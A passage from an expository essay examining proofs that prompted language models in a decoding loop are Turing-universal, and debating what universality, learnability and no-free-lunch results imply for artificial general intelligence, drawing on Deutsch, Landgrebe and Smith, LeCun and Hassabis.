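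The researchers then tested the model on all 2,027 pairs of symbols that have a rule. After some experimenting, they found a system prompt with which it got every pair right. These tests are enough for a computation of any length because each call to the model involves only the system prompt and two symbols, and until the simulated machine stops, those two symbols are always a pair the researchers have checked. They conclude, by the Church-Turing thesis, that the prompted model with extended decoding is a general-purpose computer.

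The reasoning is sound as long as the model gives identical outputs to identical inputs. Nothing in this set-up detects errors, whereas a person simulating a Turing machine can notice a mistake and go back. One wrong symbol would corrupt the tape, and a single move to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes nearly a million calls to the model.

To multiply two numbers by this method, a user would first have to design a Turing machine for multiplication and encode it in the form that U₁₅,₂ requires. The model would then apply its rules to pairs of arbitrary-looking codes, without using anything it learned about multiplication in training.

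### The result for an open model

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeat the proof with fewer rules in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. Their version of the universal Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and 14 of the rules append two symbols. They first ran this check on another Google model, Gemini-1.5-Pro-002. Google then withdrew it, so nobody else could verify the result.

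They therefore turned to Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a model whose weights Meta has published. An automated search for a system prompt started from a plain-language description of the task and used the rules the model got wrong as feedback for the next attempt. With the final prompt, at temperature zero, the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and enough computing power could repeat the test, so the Llama result is better evidence than the results for Google's models. The same paper extends the claim to untrained networks.

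Lewandowski and colleagues use the word "programmability" for how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. Their search shows that a model can be universal and still be hard to program. The model needed a carefully adjusted prompt to do what amounts to looking up entries in a table, even though the table was in its input.

### Do real language models run this way?

No ordinary chatbot generates text by reading two symbols from the front of a string and appending its answer to the back. Schuurmans and colleagues call their method a natural generalisation of ordinary decoding because the two are identical whenever the input fits in the window. In their proof, however, the window holds two symbols and the string always has at least three, so the two kinds of decoding are never identical.

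Lewandowski and colleagues have a better answer. They describe their procedure as a standard way to query a model, with a fixed system prompt in front of a moving window, and point to similar methods for handling long streams of text. They also note that ordinary products already use a stop token to end outputs of variable length. Each call to the model is indeed ordinary, and a programmer could write the surrounding software in a few lines, but the software is unusual in which text it passes to the model next.

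That part is essential, because ordinary decoding with a fixed window is not universal. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the window holds *N*, there are *V*ᴺ possible full windows. At temperature zero, a model that keeps generating must eventually return to an earlier window, and from then on it repeats itself forever. *V*ᴺ is so large that no real run would loop merely because it had run out of new windows, but a proof of universality has to cover computations of every length.

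Like every other computer, a language model needs unlimited memory to be able to carry out any computation. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that software can keep extending the string, and that people call a modern computer general-purpose because it can run arbitrary programs within its available resources. The language model fits the usual idealisation of a fixed processor with a growing memory rather well, because its weights and system prompt stay the same however long the string gets.

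### The model or the loop

A more difficult objection is that the computer may be the software around the model, with the model as only a component. This software runs a loop that stores the string, selects the next two symbols, puts the system prompt in front of them, appends the output, and checks whether the computation has finished. Without the loop, the model produces one short output and stops.

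Schuurmans and colleagues answer that they have removed the parsers of 2023 and need no computational mechanism beyond decoding. Lewandowski and colleagues say they use no external memory except the string. In their set-up, the loop does the same thing at every step whatever the symbols are, except that it recognises the signals to stop. The model makes all the decisions that depend on the content of the tape. The loop therefore does about as much as the tape and moving head do in Turing's machine, and the model takes the place of the rule table.

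This defence succeeds, but it shows how little the model contributes. A program that looked up the 2,027 rules in a list could replace the model, and the system would be just as universal and far more reliable. Schuurmans and colleagues themselves prove that extended decoding lets a 4-gram model simulate any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts each token from the three before it, and researchers used such models long before neural networks could write coherent text. The universality comes from very simple rules together with a memory that can grow.

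*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the objection further. It argues that a single transformer is not universal, even with a chain of thought, but that an agent is. An agent here is one or more transformers with a memory, some simple tools and a loop that calls them repeatedly. The paper points out that many earlier proofs allow a different transformer for each maximum input length. Someone who uses a language model, however, has one transformer for inputs of every length.

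Qiao and colleagues prove that any transformer with fixed precision, meaning that it stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, must fail on some sufficiently long input, even if it can write out its working. Sums of the form 1 + 1 + 1 + … illustrate the problem. Each additional term changes the correct answer, and a universal computer has to get every sum right. But with fixed precision, the values that encode a token's position start to repeat as the text gets longer, and very small attention weights round down to zero.

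With unlimited precision they need a different argument, which starts from the fact that attention weights sum to 1. If a text has *n* tokens and someone changes one of them (other than the last), the transformer's final output changes by at most

*C* × (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹ / *n*

where *L* is the number of layers and *C* is a constant that depends on the transformer. With two layers, the fraction is about 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. So for long enough texts, changing one digit in a sum hardly affects the output, although it changes the correct answer. The transformer cannot then prefer the right token to the alternatives by any fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues also drop the requirement of a margin and prove, under certain conditions on the training process and on how many ways of writing out the working count as acceptable, that training has zero probability of producing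 a transformer that handles all inputs. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be universal if none of these conditions applied.

These results concern texts of unlimited length, and the second bound rules out little at the lengths people use. With 32 layers, the numerator is (ln *n*)³¹, and the fraction stays above 1 until a text has about 10⁶⁸ tokens. Unless *C* is extraordinarily small, the formula does not prevent a model of that depth from handling any text that could exist. The fixed-precision result also depends on how the transformer is defined, since Qiao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Li and Wang that constant-size transformers are universal under suitable assumptions.

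Their positive result resembles the one for Gemini and Llama. In each cycle of their agent, one transformer determines whether to stop, another carries out one step of the Turing machine, and a tool writes the result to memory. Finite precision is enough because neither transformer has to process the entire history at once. A single transformer can do both jobs with different prompts.

Qiao and colleagues tested three open models, none near the 2026 frontier, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could reason in text before answering. In the other, the model repeatedly chose the next operation and calculated it, and a tool replaced that part of the expression with the result. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on errors.

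On expressions with 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each additional call could introduce an error. Over the whole test, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures such as badly formatted outputs rose from 11 to 90. Expressions with 30 operators are far too short to test a theorem about unlimited inputs, and the gains may be smaller for stronger models. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason to keep a long calculation outside the model and have the model handle one small piece at a time.

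The proofs on the two sides are compatible. Schuurmans and his colleagues treat the loop as a form of decoding and attribute universality to the language model, while Qiao and colleagues treat it as part of an agent and attribute universality to the agent. In the Gemini and Llama proofs, all but two symbols of the string lie outside the model's window, so those systems are closer to what Qiao and colleagues mean by an agent than to a transformer reading its own lengthening text. Cui, Wei and He (2026) state in the title of their position paper that the Turing-completeness of these models "relies heavily on context management".

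The third premise of the argument from the ENIAC therefore holds in the Turing sense if "language model" includes the loop and an extendable string. Including them is fair, since nobody would call the ENIAC's multiplier a general-purpose computer without the units that stored its numbers and sent it pulses.

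## What universality shows about intelligence, and what it does not

In the dispute over AGI, a proof that language models are universal computers can serve as a rebuttal to critics who say such models could never, even in principle, do what intelligence requires. Universality can also serve as a criterion for AGI, so that any system that is general in the Turing sense counts as generally intelligent.

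Lewandowski and colleagues use universality to rebut papers claiming that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own errors. They argue that if any computer can do these things, then a universal computer can do them with the right program, and so can a language model in a suitable loop. Someone who thinks that no computer could ever reason will reject the premise. But a critic who accepts that some computers can plan has to drop the claim that language models cannot do so in principle.

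Turing universality alone is a poor test for AGI, because even a washing machine's chip can pass it. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch remarks that the computer in his washing machine is universal. Manufacturers used to build custom circuits for washing machines, until it became cheaper to program a general-purpose chip. With enough memory, this chip could carry out any computation, but nobody thinks it is an AGI.

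### Universal before training

Lewandowski and colleagues also found that networks with random weights, which had never processed any text, can be universal. This makes the criterion look even worse. The researchers call these networks "randomly initialized language models", although they share only their general design with a model that has learned a language.

The network had to pass the same test as Llama, getting all 1,857 rules of the universal Lag system right. The researchers froze the random network's weights and trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, to translate between the symbols and its inputs and outputs. A prompt explaining the rules would not have worked, because a random network can't follow instructions.

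The encoder gives each symbol its own vector, and the list of these vectors is called the codebook. The frozen network receives the vectors for the two symbols at the front of the string and produces an output vector. Software rounds this output to the nearest vector in the codebook, and the decoder turns the result back into a symbol.

The earlier toy system, with the rules ab → b, bb → a and ba → b, illustrates the method. Suppose the frozen network receives two numbers and outputs their difference, ignoring the sign. If the codebook sets a = 0 and b = 1, then ab and ba both give 1, which stands for b, and bb gives 0, which stands for a, so all three rules hold. With a = 5 and b = 2, however, bb gives 0, the nearest code is 2, and the system wrongly outputs b instead of a. Training the encoder amounts to searching for codes that make the frozen network's existing behavior follow the rules.

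Lewandowski and colleagues tried three designs:

- an attention network, which uses the same mechanism as current language models
- a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state
- a "meta network", which adjusts a small linear network as it reads and resets it before each new input

The researchers drew 30 sets of random weights for each design. When each vector had 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that got all the rules right. Runs were allowed up to 20,000 training steps, but some needed only about 1,000. Each design had a minimum vector length for success, which was below 64 for some designs. Vector length also determined the size of the network's internal layers, so shorter vectors meant a smaller network.

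The codebook may account for much of the result. It contains 64 trained numbers for each of 250 symbols, counting the stop signal, or 16,000 in total. That is between eight and nine numbers for every rule. Picking one symbol out of 250 takes about 8 bits, so listing the correct outputs for all the rules would take roughly 15,000 bits, less than one bit for each number in the codebook. The codebook therefore has plenty of room for the entire rule table.

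The frozen network is still needed because every rule depends on two symbols and the encoder handles them one at a time. The network has to combine their vectors so that different pairs can lead to different outputs. Many fixed ways of combining them would probably work, since three quite different designs with random weights all succeeded.

The experiment shows universality in a model that is "untrained" only in the sense that it was not trained on text. In an ordinary language model, the table that turns tokens into vectors is part of the model, and developers train it with the other weights. Lewandowski and colleagues trained the counterpart of that table on exactly the rules they then tested. That is legitimate, because the Lag system has no other rules to get right.

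Even with this qualification, the result is awkward for anyone who uses universality as the criterion for AGI. One of these networks, together with its codebook, would count as AGI before it was trained on any text, even though it could not answer a question in English. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig avoid this problem because they judge models by their competence.

### What training adds

Lewandowski and colleagues think that training on text makes a model easier to program, but they conclude that it does not give the model its computational power. A person can describe a task to Llama in English, but has to compute a codebook to control a random network. On this view, developers who train a model to follow instructions do some of the user's prompt engineering in advance, and a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, searches for a better prompt by itself.

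They go further and argue that any failure can in principle be blamed on bad prompting, because a universal system has a suitable prompt for every computable behaviour. This is a fair reply to a researcher who sees a model fail a logic puzzle and concludes that it could never solve one, since another prompt might have worked. But a proof that the right prompt exists does not provide a practical way to find it or limit how long it could be.

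A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token prompts, so nobody can try them all. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to write long prompts with little structure, and that automated searches struggle with long sequences too. They also accept that computational complexity limits what anyone can get a model to do in practice.

The right prompt may have to be almost as long as a complete list of the answers it should produce. This follows from counting the behaviours that consist of answering "yes" or "no" to each possible string of 20 bits. There are about a million such strings, so a list of answers takes about a million bits, and each different list is a different behaviour. Each behaviour needs its own prompt, but there are far fewer prompts of up to 900,000 bits than there are behaviours, so nearly all of the behaviours need a longer prompt. The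 tasks people care about have much more structure than a random list, but universality alone does not guarantee a short prompt for any of them.

The prompt that universality guarantees is not much help to a user. If a chatbot gets a multiplication wrong, that prompt is an encoded Turing machine for multiplying, and anyone who can write one already knows how to multiply. The failure still counts against the chatbot's generality in practice, because the user wanted an answer on request.

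### Turing's own use of universality

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether any machine could do well at this game and used universality to narrow down the machines he had to consider.

Turing's argument concerns "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another according to a table of rules, as a Turing machine does. A digital computer that has the table can work out the machine's replies, and if it is fast enough and has enough storage, it can take the machine's place in the imitation game without the interrogator noticing. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing task. He could therefore ask whether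 a single computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play the game well.

Turing stressed that his question was about imaginable computers, not the ones available in 1950, and he did not infer that those could think. The Manchester computer could store about 165,000 binary digits. He expected engineering to improve enough, and thought that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

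Turing made a rough estimate of the size of that problem. He said he would be surprised if playing the game well took more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, so they might finish the job if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a faster method and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He thought the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

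Lewandowski and colleagues' distinction between power and programmability fits Turing's account well. He thought digital computers already had the power to imitate other machines, and he looked for a way to produce the program without writing it by hand. Training a language model is one such way, although predicting text is very different from the schooling he described.

### Where the intelligence would be

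A universal machine may be less intelligent than the machine it imitates. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raises this possibility in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a February 2026 Daily Nous post about four researchers who argue in *Nature* that current models are generally intelligent. Easwaran thinks Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. If intelligence means behaving in ways that suit a wide range of circumstances, speed is presumably part of it, and a universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. Easwaran suggests that the universal machine could therefore be much less intelligent, especially if the imitated machine's intelligence is in its code.

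If someone encoded a strong chess program for the universal Lag system and had Llama apply the rules, the moves would be good, though they would take a very long time to compute. But a plain list of the rules could replace Llama, so the skill at chess must be in the encoded program. If someone instead describes a position in English and asks Llama for a move, the request contains no chess program, so any skill must come from Llama's weights.

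The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on the same post, argues against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He says a large enough look-up table could in principle produce the right typed answer to every input, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who programmed it. His example works best for a table whose makers worked out each answer themselves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which its programmers could not have done, so a program can have a skill that its programmers lack.

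### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch argues from universality that AGI is possible. He told Walker and the cognitive psychologist Pinker that a universal Turing machine, given enough time and memory, can perform any computation that a physical object can. Brains are physical objects, and in his view there is nothing in them but computation. If so, some program would make an ordinary universal computer with enough memory an AGI.

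Pinker accepted that this was possible in theory but said that engineers would not reach AGI by building a universal Turing machine. Deutsch agreed. He said that such a machine can run a program for any language but doesn't come with that program built in, and that people lack the knowledge to write the program for AGI.

This program would have to be what Deutsch calls a universal explainer, a system that can in principle come to explain anything that anyone can explain. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) says that thinking creates explanatory knowledge by making guesses and criticising them, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He rejects the idea that engineers could assemble generality by adding more and more predetermined abilities.

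In the dialogue, he supported this with the example of people in 1900 who wanted to generate more electricity. They could not have known that the properties of the uranium atom would matter, so a machine they built to consider only the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant would never have invented nuclear power. A general intelligence therefore can't have fixed limits on the ideas it considers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig regard competence at unforeseen tasks as enough, whereas Deutsch wants to see new explanations.

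On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer raised an obvious difficulty for Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. Over a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people may be unable to total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether such a person could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch began his reply by saying that brain damage can leave people unable to do even what an ape can do, and he described the ability to explain as a program that has to be installed. On this view, someone can have the capacity without ever using it for physics. This also makes the claim hard to test, because failing at a task does not prove that a person lacks the capacity.

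Applying Deutsch's view to language models raises the same problem. He writes that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that nobody can state in advance which output would be correct for each input. It might refuse to play chess, or it might invent a different game. He expects people to recognise an AGI when they see one, but this gives no way to settle disagreements between observers.

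Deutsch and Pinker had such a disagreement in their dialogue around the end of 2023. Deutsch said he saw no sign of AGI and did not think ChatGPT was creative. Pinker thought it was, and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. The models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones they discussed, but better scores alone would not meet Deutsch's standard.

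Pinker also questioned whether a general intelligence has to choose its own goals. He could see why a creative machine should have no limits on its knowledge, but not why it should have none on its goals. Deutsch replied that a creative system needs values it can change in order to decide which approach to pursue. His uranium example supports Pinker's point about knowledge better than it supports this reply, because a machine could be free to consider uranium, or anything else, while its goal of producing electricity stayed fixed.

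### Universal approximation and its limits

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, pose a harder challenge to the rebuttal. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, their reply to critics of their earlier book on the subject, argues that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They say nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being in a natural and social environment, so no program can reproduce human intelligence.

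Some of their critics appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which concerns a different kind of universality from Turing's. Take a network with one layer of units between input and output:

*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*)

Here *x* is a list of input numbers, *A*, *b* and *C* contain the weights, and σ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately. Suppose σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network of this form stays within that margin of *f* throughout the region. Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved early versions of the theorem in 1989.

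Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits of the theorem. It states that suitable weights exist, but does not imply that training on finite data will find them. It covers only a bounded region, so a network could match a sine wave closely for inputs from 0 to 10 and be badly wrong at 1,000. It also assumes there is a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is such a function.

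They are right that the theorem cannot show that anyone will succeed in training an AGI. The proofs about Turing machines have the same limit, since a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Unlike the theorem, though, these proofs cover inputs of any length.

### The argument from physics

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1985, Deutsch extended the Church-Turing thesis from rote methods to physics by proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, though he says that a Turing machine can compute the same functions. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some computer could simulate it.

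Landgrebe and Smith object that this principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, these would have to describe roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They also say that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

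This last objection relies on their main technical idea, ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all possible cases at one moment. They take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% per round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. If she starts with $100, she has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the average over all possible players is about $13,150, because a few become very rich.

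Machine learning usually assumes that a system will face the same distribution of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic and that the distribution of cases it presents keeps changing, so good results on past data do not guarantee good results in the future. They conclude that no amount of training can produce an adequate model of human intelligence.

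### The best reply

The best reply starts from what Landgrebe and Smith concede. They are materialists, and they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. They claim that nobody can obtain these. This leaves the rebuttal from universality largely intact, because that rebuttal concerns only what a computer could do with the right program. Their impossibility claim depends on the difficulty of finding that program.

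Engineers do not have to measure a brain to find a program that produces intelligence. Turing wanted to allow for machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because the builders used largely experimental methods. Developers of language models are in a similar position, because they choose a network and a training method but don't write down equations for the abilities that result.

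Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and each person learns from a limited past in a changing world. If changing distributions made this ability impossible to acquire, people could not have it either. They therefore need another reason why a brain can acquire it and a trained machine cannot. They could deny that the brain's activity is computable, but that would conflict with their concession.

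Their point that a simulation follows only one course of events is also weaker than it looks. A simulated brain might fail to predict what a particular person will say tomorrow and still answer questions as sensibly as that person does. A human life follows only one course of events too, and nobody has to predict the whole environment to be intelligent.

Turing programmed the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, to answer any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones. The example supports Landgrebe and Smith to some extent, because observers may be unable to work out a program from its behaviour. But a computer was producing the replies, so failure to work out the program would not have shown that the behaviour was beyond computation. Turing made the same point about people, arguing that scientists could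 never say they had searched long enough to be sure that no complete laws of human behaviour exist.

The reply does not show that training will find the right program. Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is implausible, because almost every long request is a new sequence, and models answer many of them well. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations that differ from the training data in some deeper way, and only tests on unfamiliar tasks can show how models handle those.

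## Whether any system with limited resources is general

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a machine could match human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, expects that machines will, but he denies that human intelligence is general. His denial led to a public dispute in December 2025 with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, over whether a system with limited time and memory can be general.

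### The exchange of December 2025

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that people think they are general, but that this is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, where good play requires looking ahead through many possible moves. Human brains lack the speed and memory for this, so cheap machines beat nearly everyone.

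Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but said that generality depends on what a system can do in theory. He said a general system, "in the Turing Machine sense", has an architecture "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

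LeCun replied that a person with enough pens and paper is indeed Turing-complete, but hopelessly inefficient at most computations.

He had little choice but to concede the point, since Turing modelled his machine on a person with paper. The complaint about efficiency is also fair. A person who applied one rule per second would need almost 32 years for a billion steps, which an ordinary processor can finish in about a second. The language models in the construction by Schuurmans and his colleagues are also extremely inefficient.

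Hassabis does not seem to think that generality in the Turing sense is enough for AGI either. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) reports that Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. If foundation models are already approximate Turing machines but nowhere near AGI, AGI must require something more. Hassabis said that current systems still needed, among other things, to learn from a few examples, to learn continuously, and to have better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

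The two men therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Both think today's models fall short of human intelligence, and both accept that finite systems specialise. They still disagree about whether "general" is a reasonable word for a system that could do anything computable if it had unlimited resources.

### A general method that runs out of time

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun uses a program from the 1950s to show why generality in the theoretical sense is not enough. The program, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, was based on the idea that a machine can solve any problem if it can generate possible solutions and check them. This covers an enormous range of problems in principle, but the search usually takes too long.

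The travelling salesman problem, which LeCun mentions, shows how quickly this happens. A salesman has to visit each of several cities once and return home by the shortest route. If direction doesn't matter, *n* cities allow (*n* − 1)!/2 different routes, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. A computer that checks a billion routes per second would need these times to try them all:

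| Cities | Routes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | About 6 × 10¹⁶ | Nearly two years |
| 25 | About 3 × 10²³ | Nearly ten million years |

No reasonable increase in speed would make it practical to try every route through a hundred cities. People still plan routes through hundreds of cities, because better algorithms rule out most routes without checking them, and a slightly longer route is usually good enough. The example therefore supports LeCun's claim that a universal method can be useless, but it does not show that useful systems have to be narrow, since a program that only planned routes would have the same problem if it tried every one.

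### LeCun's count

LeCun also supported his claim about human specialisation with a calculation. Suppose an image consists of a million dots, each black or white, and someone has to answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it shows a cat. The answers to one such question, for every possible image, form a function from a million bits to one bit. The number of functions grows very quickly with the number of input bits:

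| Input bits | Possible inputs | Possible yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

Each function assigns a yes or a no to every input, so each further input doubles the number of functions.

LeCun then estimates how many of these functions a brain could compute. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allows 32 bits to describe each, which makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. These bits can be set in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, so the brain can compute at most that many functions. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for all possible functions has 301,030. LeCun considers humans ridiculously specialised because the brain can compute such a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

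The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite machine. A computer with a terabyte of memory has 8 × 10¹² bits, so it can hold at most 2^(8 × 10¹²) different programs, with an exponent 400 times smaller than the brain's. Storing an arbitrary function of a million bits would take about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ bits, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The same problem arises with much smaller inputs. The terabyte computer cannot store some yes-or-no functions of 43 bits, and on LeCun's figures a brain cannot store some functions of 52 bits, which is less than seven characters of ordinary text. After its conversion in 1948, the ENIAC had about 4,200 decimal digits for programs and data together, or roughly 14,000 bits, which is too few to store some functions of 14 bits. By this standard nobody has built a general-purpose computer, and the term would not distinguish the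 ENIAC from Colossus.

Nearly all the functions that are out of reach have no description much shorter than the full list of their answers, as with the yes-or-no answers to strings of 20 bits, so nobody could ask for them. Suppose a user may type a request of up to a million characters, at 8 bits each. There are fewer than 2^8,000,001 possible requests, and a terabyte of memory can easily store any one of them. The count therefore gives no reason to think that the computer lacks room for a task somebody could describe to it. It might lack the time to carry out the task, as with the travelling salesman, but that is a separate limit and depends on the task.

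LeCun told Manyika that on any measure of complexity almost everything is random, apart from a tiny number of things that count as simple on that measure. He takes this as a reason why no intelligence can be completely general. He is right if "completely general" means able to handle every possible function. But his observation also means that the percentage of possible functions a system can handle is a poor measure of anything people want from a general system, because almost all of those functions are random.

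Chess is a better example than the count, since its rules fit on a page and people care about the game. But it mainly shows that human skill is low compared with what is possible, not that the range of human skills is narrow. Most people can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a legal, if weak, game. A chess computer plays far better but can't learn draughts. Agüera y Arcas's distinction between how general and how intelligent a system is applies here.

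### Computing a function and learning it

Universality does not establish Hassabis's claim, which was about learning. A universal machine needs the right program, and learning means finding that program, or an equivalent one, from experience.

A simple program for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, could guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. An opponent who chooses the digits can make every guess wrong by always choosing the opposite. The first guess is 0, so the opponent writes 1. The program then guesses 1, so the opponent writes 0. The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the program never guesses a digit correctly.

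A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same trick produces a different sequence that it gets wrong. The trick works against any predictor that is a computer program, because the opponent only has to run that program and reverse its guesses. The resulting sequence is therefore computable too, so no single program can learn to predict every computable sequence from its past digits, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

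Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong if "data" means examples, but it is more plausible if the data can include instructions. Someone who is told "alternate between 1 and 0" can continue the sequence without further learning, and a universal machine can run whatever program it receives. But somebody else has to find the program first, as the ENIAC's users did. Hassabis may have meant only that the architecture could in principle represent any computable function after suitable training, which is a claim about what weights exist.

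The sequences that make a good predictor fail are rather artificial, since whoever produces them has to know exactly how the predictor works. Real problems usually aren't designed to make every guess wrong, so whether a system learns well in practice depends on which problems it encounters. Current models also have more ordinary limits. In Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, for example, Hassabis says that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet".

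### No free lunch

LeCun's other argument against complete generality rests on the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version for search and optimisation in 1997, and Wolpert proved similar results for learning from examples. The learning result is roughly that if every possible function is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they have not seen.

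A case with two input bits is small enough to check by hand. A learner sees two examples: for the input 00 the answer is 0, and for 11 it is 1. It has to predict the answers for 01 and 10. Four rules fit the examples:

- AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1
- OR, which gives 1 if at least one bit is 1
- "copy the first bit"
- "copy the second bit"

Suppose one learner always assumes AND and another always assumes "copy the first bit". The table shows how many of the two unseen answers each gets right.

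| True rule | Answer for 01 | Answer for 10 | Learner assuming AND | Learner assuming "copy the first bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy the second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Both learners get one answer out of two right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. Any other way of guessing has the same average, because each unseen answer is 0 in exactly half of the cases.

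The result changes when some rules are more common than others. If "copy the first bit" is the true rule half the time and the other three are equally likely, the second learner averages about 1.33 correct answers, while the first still averages 1. A learner can therefore do better than chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it faces. Hassabis conceded this when he said that a finite system has to specialise around the problems it is learning.

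LeCun draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem. He told Manyika that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and that intelligence "has to be specialized". But a small share of all possible tasks can still include almost every task that anyone will ever face. Nearly all possible images look like television static, for example, whereas photographs contain edges, surfaces and repeated shapes. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data tend to be much simpler than data drawn at random from all possibilities, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields. If their argument is right, one learner can suit many kinds of problem because the problems have something in common.

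A learner that relies on regularities in its problems is specialised in one sense, since it would do no better than chance on random functions. But the same is true of a program built only for chess or for proteins, so the no-free-lunch theorem is no reason to prefer narrow systems to broad ones. It implies that a designer should match the learner to the expected problems, which may be very varied.

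### A measure of universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that covers all computable tasks without treating them as equally important. Legg is the same researcher who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and he later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

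Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Its terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, considered as a rule that chooses each action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess can be an environment, with a reward for winning.
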